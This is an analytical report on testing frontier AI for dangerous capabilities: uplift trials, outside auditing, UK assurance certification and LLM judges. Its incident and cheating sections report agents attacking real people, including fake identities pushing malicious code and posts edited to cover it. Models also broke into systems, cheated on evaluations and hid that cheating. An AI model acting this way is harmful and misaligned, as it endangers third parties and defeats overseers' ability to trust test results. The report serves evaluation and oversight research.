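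Other developers run small human trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing model, by having novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Graders looked for 14 things that a workable plan should contain. The trial included no laboratory work, covered one pathogen and did not produce a statistically significant result, as Reflection acknowledges. A trial like this can still reveal a very large difference between models, but interpreting its result takes a lot of judgment.

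Amazon has tried to reduce that interpretation by setting the rules in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines who counts as a non-expert, which threats the study covers and how large an improvement counts as material. For most threats, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. The non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Some used a model from the start, and others used a search engine. Part of the search-engine group revised their plans the next day with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

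Graders sometimes rated plans that people wrote with the model as equal to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological threats. A developer whose policy referred to "expert-level instructions" might therefore reach a different verdict from one whose policy referred to uplift, even with the same plans and graders. Clear rules show which standard a developer chose, but they don't settle which is better. Because nobody carried out the plans, the ratings also depend on the graders' judgement of what would work.

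Developers can also add safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stricter protections in 2025. METR recommends preparing safeguards before a laboratory trial shows they are urgent, because safeguards take months to build and need practice in real use. For automated AI research, Anthropic has moved further from testing by relying on a forecast, while METR independently assessed in October 2026 how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

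As a result, written procedures can settle less of the decision, even though more of them are being written. When models scored below experts, an assistant could compare two numbers and report that a model had passed. Now a developer may have a saturated quiz, an exploratory test with no threshold and a small trial without a significant result, and somebody has to decide what they mean together. The Active Site trial was a good example of written method, with advance registration, random assignment and graders who didn't know which group a sample came from. But it took four people more than a year to set up and run, and METR thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them well.

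Expert judgement is not necessarily more accurate than test scores. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the 17 virologists expected 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks, while the superforecasters expected 16%. The actual figure was 5%. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but the virologists' knowledge of laboratories clearly didn't prevent a large error. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Developers who rely on experts could at least ask them for numerical forecasts before a trial and record whose forecasts were right. This practice would be easy to codify.

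### Acting on an imperfect score

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that deciding whether to add safeguards doesn't always require an accurate measure of danger. Let *p* be the probability that a model with a high score would give attackers substantial help, *L* the expected harm that safeguards would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*. If *L* is 50 times *C*, they are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2%, so the developer doesn't need to know whether *p* is 10% or 60%. On this reasoning, a high score on a virology quiz can still justify filtering a model's answers even if the quiz overstates the danger.

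The argument is weaker when safeguards have serious downsides. Filters that block dangerous biology also block some legitimate scientists, and METR expects this problem to grow as models become more useful for research. The argument also works better for a first layer of protection than for later ones. If every new model beats the experts on the same quiz, the results can justify giving them all the same filter, but can't show which of them need something stronger.

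A low score can justify leaving safeguards off only if the test measures something an attacker couldn't do without and the evaluator has elicited the model's abilities well. For example, a beginner who can't keep cells alive won't get far with a virus, but a model that does badly on trivia about viruses might still be a good laboratory assistant. The kind of attacker also matters, because a state weapons programme might get less relative help from a model than a beginner would and still do more harm with it.

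Occasional laboratory trials can show how far to trust benchmarks. METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and using benchmarks for the models that come out in between. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, at $2.9 million and that of the VCT at $0.4 million. Time is a greater difficulty than money, since four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way.

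Parry and colleagues' survey suggests what such trials can contribute. Before seeing the trial's results, forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and afterwards at 0.2%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. When asked to imagine a later trial in which models raised success from 5% to 25%, forecasters put the chance at 0.7%. These estimates are opinions, but they connect a measured result to a level of danger, which a quiz score alone can't do.

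METR's plan depends on being able to correct a mistake. A developer that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds that beginners get more help than the benchmarks suggested, though it will have accepted a somewhat higher risk for a few months. METR says the plan fails if the harm possible in those months is intolerable, if the next trial is too far off, or if the developer can't withdraw the release. A developer that lets anyone download its model can't withdraw it, so it has to consider what people might do with the model after years of practice and with tools that don't exist yet, which neither a question set nor an eight-week trial can measure.

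## Whether testing can be handed to contractors and certified newcomers

METR has complained that too few people can run laboratory trials well, and the same is true of much dangerous-capability testing. Developers and governments could get more testing done by contracting work to outside firms, including firms whose staff have a certificate instead of years on an experienced team. Some of this already happens. How much further it can go depends partly on whether newcomers can do the work, whether developers will give them access to unreleased models, and whether they can test those models without harming anyone.

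### Who tests now, and on what terms

Outside testers of frontier models include government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart at NIST, non-profits such as METR, and companies such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Scale AI. Their arrangements differ. AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, such as those it announced with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. OpenAI has Irregular test its models, and Scale AI built its DualChem benchmark with the American institute.

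*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that any customer has. A few got earlier or deeper access, typically under one-off confidential contracts, and developers could influence what these evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published. A reader of three reassuring outside reports on a model therefore can't tell whether a fourth evaluator found something worse.

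Evaluators also get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's early plan for tiered testing allowed one to two weeks for the automated tests alone. Better software has probably shortened the automated tests since then, but it can't do much to speed up a study with human volunteers.

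Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. A developer and an evaluator could accept both documents and still disagree about what is appropriate or sufficient for a particular test.

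Charnock and colleagues tried to make the wording more concrete by defining three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its answers, which may be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and suits a model that is much more capable than its predecessor. With white-box access, evaluators can examine everything inside the model and train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for models whose release depends on the results. They also want the developer to share more information at each level, including its own test results.

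These levels of access limit which methods newcomers can use. Further training was the most reliable way to bring out hidden abilities in the password-locked models, but an evaluator with only black-box access can't use it, even if they are certified.

### Which tasks developers buy in

Developers hire outsiders for work that ranges from fairly routine to highly specialised. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these outsiders confirm developers' own results, test models by different methods, and supply expertise or staff that developers lack.

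Outside assessors can sometimes confirm a result by running the test again, and they usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, from the exact prompts to the marking rules. The Forum acknowledges that these are often hard to provide. A competent newcomer who had both could probably rerun the test, because the developer's staff would already have made the difficult choices.

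Other kinds of confirmation take more experience. An assessor may have to decide whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. Assessors also review the whole argument that a model is safe, looking for weak steps such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. The Forum wants these reviewers to understand both the threat and the logic of safety arguments, and accepts that they will reach different conclusions from one another.

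Developers hire contractors to add staff in the weeks before a release, when testing is busiest, and to cover subjects they can't cover themselves, such as classified information about weapons. A newly certified tester could help in the busy weeks but wouldn't have the background or security clearance for the classified work. Outsourcing a task doesn't show that it has become routine, since companies contract out specialist work such as tax litigation as well as routine work such as office cleaning.

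Developers mostly make the initial assessment of a model, judge whether it has crossed a threshold, and choose the safeguards themselves. The Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal processes but not replace them. Its members are the developers, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although their staff do know the models best.

### Britain's attempt to make a profession

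The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is a plan to professionalise AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Most of this work, such as checking a recruitment tool for bias or reviewing how a bank manages its AI systems, has little to do with severe harm. The government distinguishes it from AISI's narrower work on the security risks of advanced AI. The roadmap's figures of 524 companies and about £1 billion in value added in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the size of the market for dangerous-capability testing.

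Customers have no easy way to judge the quality of an assurance firm, and the government considered three remedies:

- Certify or register individuals who have the necessary skills.
- Certify processes, such as a particular method of testing a model's performance.
- Accredit firms, through the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), as competent and impartial.

The government decided to start with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Assurance firms do such varied work that one set of requirements for them all would be hard to write, and few technical standards existed to accredit them against.

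Its main objection to certifying processes was that best practice was still emerging, so a certificate might risk "inferring consensus where it does not exist". Certification would also make methods harder to update. In cybersecurity, certifying a product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average. If a firm had applied in summer 2025 to certify a hacking test with AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens, it might have received the certificate just as the cap became far too low.

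Certified individuals can change their methods without applying for a new certificate. But examiners need to know which skills to test, and the government found it unclear what combination assurance work requires. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI and data science, found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. So, at least in 2025, the main way into the wider field was still to join a firm and learn there.

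The government handed the next steps to a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, and launched in June 2026. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, runs the consortium's industry advisory group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's first-year tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance firms need from their clients. These are meant to lead to a certificate, probably for AI auditors first.

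The consortium does not appear to have finished any of the three yet. techUK's *One year on* (2026), a notice for a conference on 28 September, describes all of them as underway. It also mentions a new Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, and discusses what an £11 million innovation fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The government had planned to open that fund in the spring. A few months is a short time to establish a profession, but AISI published evaluations of several new models over the same period.

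A code of ethics might help dangerous-capability testing more than most assurance work. Testers handle unreleased models and learn which prompts bypass the models' safeguards. If a professional body could expel testers who leaked this information, and developers hired only members of that body, testers would have much more to lose by leaking. A voluntary code without such a body to enforce it would give developers less reason to trust testers they don't know.

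In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want to move faster. They propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical national infrastructure, and that UKAS then certify the firms that meet them. These firms would get their first customers through government contracts and use Inspect as common software. They accept that this would take AISI beyond its present remit. They also have to answer the government's objection that there are too few standards to hold firms to, although AISI is better placed than most to write some.

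### What an auditor would need at each level

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale for the developers of the most advanced models. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The table gives the main requirements, and the costs in it are the group's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | Auditor | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
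| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer does not pay | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus hardware, secure records and surprise inspections | Accredited auditors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

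AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached by the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples of it. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026, but the two highest levels still needed research. AAL-4 is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

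A newcomer could most easily start at AAL-1, since it has lighter requirements for independence and doesn't call for accreditation. But an AAL-1 audit can't detect abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, and its auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. An inexperienced firm could carry out an AAL-1 audit properly and report no evidence of a dangerous ability that a better team with more access would have found. Readers who know what AAL-1 means would at least be aware of this limitation.

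At AAL-2, an auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, look for deliberate underperformance, and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its written policies. Machine-learning engineers are not usually expected to interview people, and an accountant or a former detective might be better at noticing that two managers have given different accounts of the same release decision.

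The proposal deals with this by letting a lead auditor hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the result. Newcomers could then do a narrow task, such as running the cyber tests, under somebody who knows what the results are for. This may be the most realistic way to hand over routine work, and it resembles how auditing firms use junior staff. It would also keep newcomers in contact with experienced people, which a separate testing company might not.

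The subcontractors could all do their jobs well and still miss the main risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company because an audit could cover its flagship product while a riskier model runs internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a contractor hired to test a finished product would have had no reason to examine that evaluation.

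They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialities, and a body to supervise the auditors, like the board that Congress created after Enron. Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models or would like to, including METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions. They would gain from a requirement to hire auditors, which makes their warnings about audits turning into box-ticking more persuasive.

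### Agents that attacked real people

Two incidents in July 2026 changed what a contractor must be able to do. In one, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. Its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking requests, switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

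In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

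Another agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. This use of one model's misbehaviour by another is relevant to outside evaluators because they often test several developers' models at once.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's two came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have been among the 43 with Mythos 5, a rate of about 21%. Evaluators who follow written guidance sensibly begin with a small pilot. If the runs were independent, a pilot of five runs with Mythos 5 would have had about a 31% chance of showing no unsanctioned actions.

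AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within about an hour. They had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the permitted systems to solve the task, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. Nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet.

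The other incident involved Irregular, which was running hacking puzzles on OpenAI's models. The models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular had misconfigured the environment, and they did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address. One model broke into the real website through a basic security flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the puzzle, and used login details it found there.

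A good checklist could probably have prevented Irregular's incident. Before each test, somebody could try to reach an outside website from inside the environment, and puzzle designers could use web addresses that nobody can register. A newcomer could learn both steps in an afternoon.

A checklist would have been less useful to AISI, which had deliberately switched on internet access to match what a real attacker would have. This was common practice among evaluators, and a manual from the year before might well have recommended the same setup. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI also wrote the sandboxing guidelines that other evaluators use, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the incident. Training newcomers to the standard of the best existing team would not have prevented it.

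Both organisations paused some testing, and the incidents have led to more written procedures. AISI tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. Internet access was the default in its cyber ranges before the incident, but staff now have to justify it. OpenAI began a review of its terms for outside testing, including how it handles requests for lowered safeguards, when a test must stop, and how quickly testers must report an incident. AISI had told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after discovering it. Irregular is writing a paper on how to contain cyber evaluations.

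By the end of September, AISI had also used the incident to build test simulations of this kind of attack on software projects, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. An evaluator who learned containment on the models of early 2026 would therefore already need to be more careful.

These changes make testing safer but harder for a small firm to do. Several AISI teams worked on them for about two months, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough" (Muncaster 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). A contractor with ten employees would struggle to watch every run live, let alone get help from a national security agency.

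Small firms could rent a secure testing environment. But a developer that owned the environment might be able to watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want environments that hide the tests from the developer and the model's internals from the evaluator. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

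### Seventeen days without early access

In September 2026, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the administration reasoned that the United States should check the models first because the developers were American. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted AISI's access to its new model Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

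The administration reversed its position in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, more than twice as long as AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could have finished a model, had others test it and released it before AISI's access returned.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on goodwill. It had built up a lot of goodwill through three years of collaboration and by finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. This didn't help when the American government objected, because the objection concerned nationality, not competence. A British contractor certified by UKAS would have been in the same position, but with no government to negotiate for it.

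An outside firm can avoid this problem by testing models that anyone can download, which it can also train further and examine internally. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A firm without privileged access can therefore do useful work on dangerous capabilities, but it will usually be testing abilities that closed models have had for several months. It can test the newest closed models only after release and with their safeguards on.

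### What limits outsourcing

Skill is no longer the main obstacle to rerunning an existing question set, though it still matters for long biology tasks, unfamiliar models and arguments about thresholds. Noticing that an accepted practice has become dangerous also takes skill, and AISI's incident suggests that even the experts don't have enough of it.

Money limits evaluators more than developers. AAL-1 audits of six models a year would cost a company between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, which is little for a leading developer. But the audits are voluntary, so a developer that skips them avoids both the fee and the delay. A new testing firm has to pay for staff and secure computers before it knows whether anyone will hire it.

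Access is a tighter limit than either for the models that matter most, and developers have a legitimate reason to restrict it. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) consulted 39 experts on the security risks of giving evaluators access to frontier models. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the risks included stolen passwords and evaluators who keep access they no longer need, because there is no standard procedure for revoking it. An intruder able to alter a model's internals could change its behaviour without setting off an alarm.

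Adding contractors increases the risk that somebody steals a model. Suppose each firm with access has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is about 10% with five firms and about 45% with 30. Spreading the work among many small companies could make testing cheaper and more independent, but also make theft much more likely.

Accreditation may be more useful as proof of information security than as proof of skill in evaluation. Assessors have been checking firms' information security for decades, and the standards are settled. They can find out whether a firm removes former employees' accounts, for example, without agreeing on how many tokens a hacking test needs. A developer could then reasonably give an unfamiliar firm more access if it were accredited. Britain's consortium is working on what information clients should share,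 so it could link each level of access to a level of security.

Accreditation would do less to make auditors independent, since an accredited firm still wants its client to hire it again. A regulator with the power to require access could address both problems by assigning and paying the auditors itself, as researchers did in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Britain would need new legislation to create that power, and the leading developers are American. They might admit an auditor if British law made it a condition of selling in Britain, but the law would have little effect on a model that a company used only in its own offices in California.

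## How much of the testing AI can do

A small testing firm without enough staff to mark answers and watch every run could give some of the work to AI systems. Evaluators already use AI at every stage, from writing test scenarios to drafting the report. But the tools that automate the most test models' behavior rather than their capabilities. The evidence on how well AI marks answers and reads transcripts is also much better than the evidence on how well it does the other tasks.

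### Writing and running tests

Anthropic has released two tools, Petri and Bloom, partly because evaluations take a long time to develop and can soon become obsolete. Petri tests for tendencies such as deception and flattery. A researcher describes a situation, an "auditor" model acts it out with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic says this lets researchers test many ideas about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

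Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. An add-on called Dish makes the tests harder for a model to recognise by using the instructions and software that surround the model in real use.

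*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to measure how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. An AI agent works out what the behaviour would look like, writes scenarios meant to provoke it, and runs them, playing the user and simulating any tool responses. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set. The team took a few days to produce tests of four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, and run them on 16 models.

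To test Bloom, researchers instructed models to show ten odd behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one.

The results depended on which AI did the testing. For one trait, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about 6 points when most models ran the scenarios, but by only 1 point when GPT-5 did. Someone using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely there. The choice of model also affected the questions. On political topics, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model did.

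Bloom's approach would be hard to adapt to dangerous capabilities because the AI makes up the environment as it goes along. A model that lies to a simulated user has still lied, but if it attacks a simulated server, another language model decides whether the attack works, and may get this wrong. A hacking test therefore needs a real computer with a real flaw. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) also generates scenarios automatically, but it tests how safely agents behave.

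In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give AI agents a task closer to capability testing. The agents get an expensive benchmark and must build a cheaper one that distinguishes between models in the same way. This could save evaluators a lot of money, but somebody has to build the expensive benchmark first, and a faithful copy would reproduce its faults.

AI can also help check environments. In July 2026 AISI described using frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. A check like that might have caught the error that gave OpenAI's models internet access during Irregular's hacking puzzles.

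Evaluators can also have a language model tune the prompts, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows. The model proposes new wordings, and a program tries them and keeps those that score highest. This works only if the scoring is reliable. If it isn't, the program will select the prompts that gain the most from scoring errors.

### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

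A program can mark a hacking puzzle by checking whether the model found the right string of characters. A long answer about laboratory technique has to be read, and an LLM judge with a marking scheme now often does this. In the Bloom study, the best judge was Claude Opus 4.1. Its scores on 40 transcripts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with a human's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.75. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team had refined its instructions partly by looking at these two models' mistakes.

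Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a result. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks and succeeds at 100. The judge correctly passes 90% of the successes, which is 90 tasks, and wrongly passes 5% of the 900 failures, which is another 45. The reported success rate is then 13.5% instead of 10%, and a third of the passes are mistakes. The false passes add up because failures outnumber successes nine to one, which is common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

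An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Let *s* be the share of successes the judge passes, *f* the share of failures it passes, and *θ* the true success rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the reported rate *p* is then *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). Rearranging gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

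*θ* = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*) = (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10

To estimate *s* and *f*, people have to mark a sample of the outputs themselves. If they mark 200, they will find about 20 successes and 180 failures. A judge that wrongly passes nine of those 180 failures has an estimated *f* of 5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 2.7% to 9.2%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the corrected success rate could be between about 5% and 12%.

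Very small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge that checked whether AI recommendations came from a given catalogue. For one catalogue, the sample contained only three human-labelled items from outside it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction is also unstable when the judge barely distinguishes success from failure, because *s* − *f* is then close to zero.

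The sample goes out of date, too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing it for another model assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the next model also succeeds 10% of the time, but its failures are more convincing and the judge passes 10% of them. The judge would report 18%, which the old correction would turn into 15.3%. The developer would think the model's ability had risen by half when it hadn't changed. A new task can cause the same problem, since a judge that reliably spots a wrong quantity in a chemistry answer may overlook a missing step in a virology protocol. People therefore have to mark a fresh sample whenever the model, the task or the judge changes.

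The International Network suggests another technique, prediction-powered inference, which uses a sample of the tested model's outputs that people have marked. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the success rate people found in the sample and adds the difference between the judge's rate on all the outputs and its rate on the sample. If people found a 10% success rate, and the judge's rate was 13.5% on the sample and 14.5% on all the outputs, the estimate would be 11%.

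These corrections can't fix a test with the wrong questions. The International Network warns that deciding to automate marking can lead evaluators to test what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know. For example, a firm might want to know whether a model could help a beginner rescue a failing cell culture, but use multiple-choice questions because they are much cheaper to mark. It would then get a precise measurement of textbook knowledge. The Network wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether machine marking suits their purpose. That decision will probably get harder as automation improves, because easily scored tests will become cheaper and therefore more attractive compared with laboratory trials.

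### Reading transcripts

Evaluators need transcripts to find out how a model got its score, but there are too many for people to read them all. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, its tests produce thousands, each equivalent to dozens of pages. Staff from AISI, its American counterpart CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), METR and other organisations wrote a guide to analysing transcripts, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). In the guide's steps, evaluators decide what they want to find out, organise the records, read some by hand and narrow the question. They then build a scanner, check it against human labels and use the results. A scanner can be a simple keyword search or a language model that looks for a particular pattern.

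In the guide's main example, models did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Researchers read some of the transcripts and found that models had sometimes refused to take key steps. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so the researchers had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories. At first, this model sometimes continued the hacking task in a transcript instead of classifying it. After improvements, it chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 transcripts.

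That is excellent performance, but the pattern is fairly easy to recognise. One researcher labelled the validation set, because whether a model refused is relatively objective. Dubois and colleagues list harder open questions, including how large a validation sample should be and how much accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

Cheating is harder to define than refusal. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), CAISI gave three reviewer models each transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat. The reviewers rated their confidence that the model had cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average of at least 5. CAISI reports that cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and at least 4.8% on an internal test of known software flaws. In the internal test, models crashed the target server instead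 of exploiting the flaw.

When cheating is rare, a scanner can save people a lot of reading. Suppose 30 of 10,000 transcripts contain successful cheating, and a scanner catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 27 real cases and about 100 false ones, so a person can check them all. The three missed cases are much harder to find. If someone reads 300 unflagged transcripts and finds no cheating, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain any, which could still mean nearly 100 cases.

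AISI's own monitor looked for attempts to cheat, successful or not. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A configuration mistake made one model's task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A security alert revealed the attempt.

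Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked them, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI treats its monitor's figures as lower bounds and still has people review transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes.

Transcripts can also show that a test is too harsh. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests. They gave two LLM judges the full transcript of each attempt and the official answer, but not the score, and asked whether the attempt deserved to pass. People then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. With those removed, the average share of tasks that agents solved on all five attempts rose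 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Another team had already found many of the same faults, which supports the result.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that if AI checks AI evaluations, somebody still has to evaluate the checker. They reply that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the whole task. This is persuasive for behaviour that leaves a visible trace, such as searching the web for an answer, but less so when the checker has to judge whether a new laboratory method would work.

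### Related judges and outputs that experts can't check

An AI judge may be lenient towards a model that resembles it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked the same eight answers to medical questions without being told which model had written each one. Judges placed the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers when they had no marking criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to favour their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

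Some of the apparent favouritism may be deserved, because a family's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that separated bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers. Judges also don't always favour their own family. In the study of AI recommendations, the judge was no more lenient towards the model from its own company than towards the other three. Evaluators therefore have to measure the bias on their own test.

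In a capability test, a judge that scores related models too generously makes them look more dangerous than they are, which at least errs towards caution. Leniency is worse in a scanner that looks for cheating, because it hides the cheating. Developers could use judges from several companies, but they may not want to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor. Running an open-weight judge on their own computers would keep the transcripts in-house.

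All these checks depend on people who can mark the sample correctly, and models already outscore most virologists on questions in the virologists' own specialities. Suppose a model succeeds at 100 of 1,000 tasks and the judge marks all 1,000 correctly, but the human experts mark 20 of the successes as failures because the method is unfamiliar to them. If the evaluator treats the experts' marks as the truth, the judge appears to pass 2.2% of failures, and the correction lowers the measured success rate from an accurate 10% to 8%. The evaluator couldn't detect this error from the numbers.

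Evaluators can check outcomes directly instead of relying on experts' opinions, either by running an attack against a test computer or by having a laboratory try out a harmless procedure. Laboratory trials are too slow and expensive to use for thousands of answers. Outcomes also don't show whether the model cheated, and AISI expects that manual review and AI monitors may become less effective at detecting cheating as models improve.

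### The work left to people

AI can already draft a report, as Bloom does, but someone still has to decide what the results mean. METR (2026) faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

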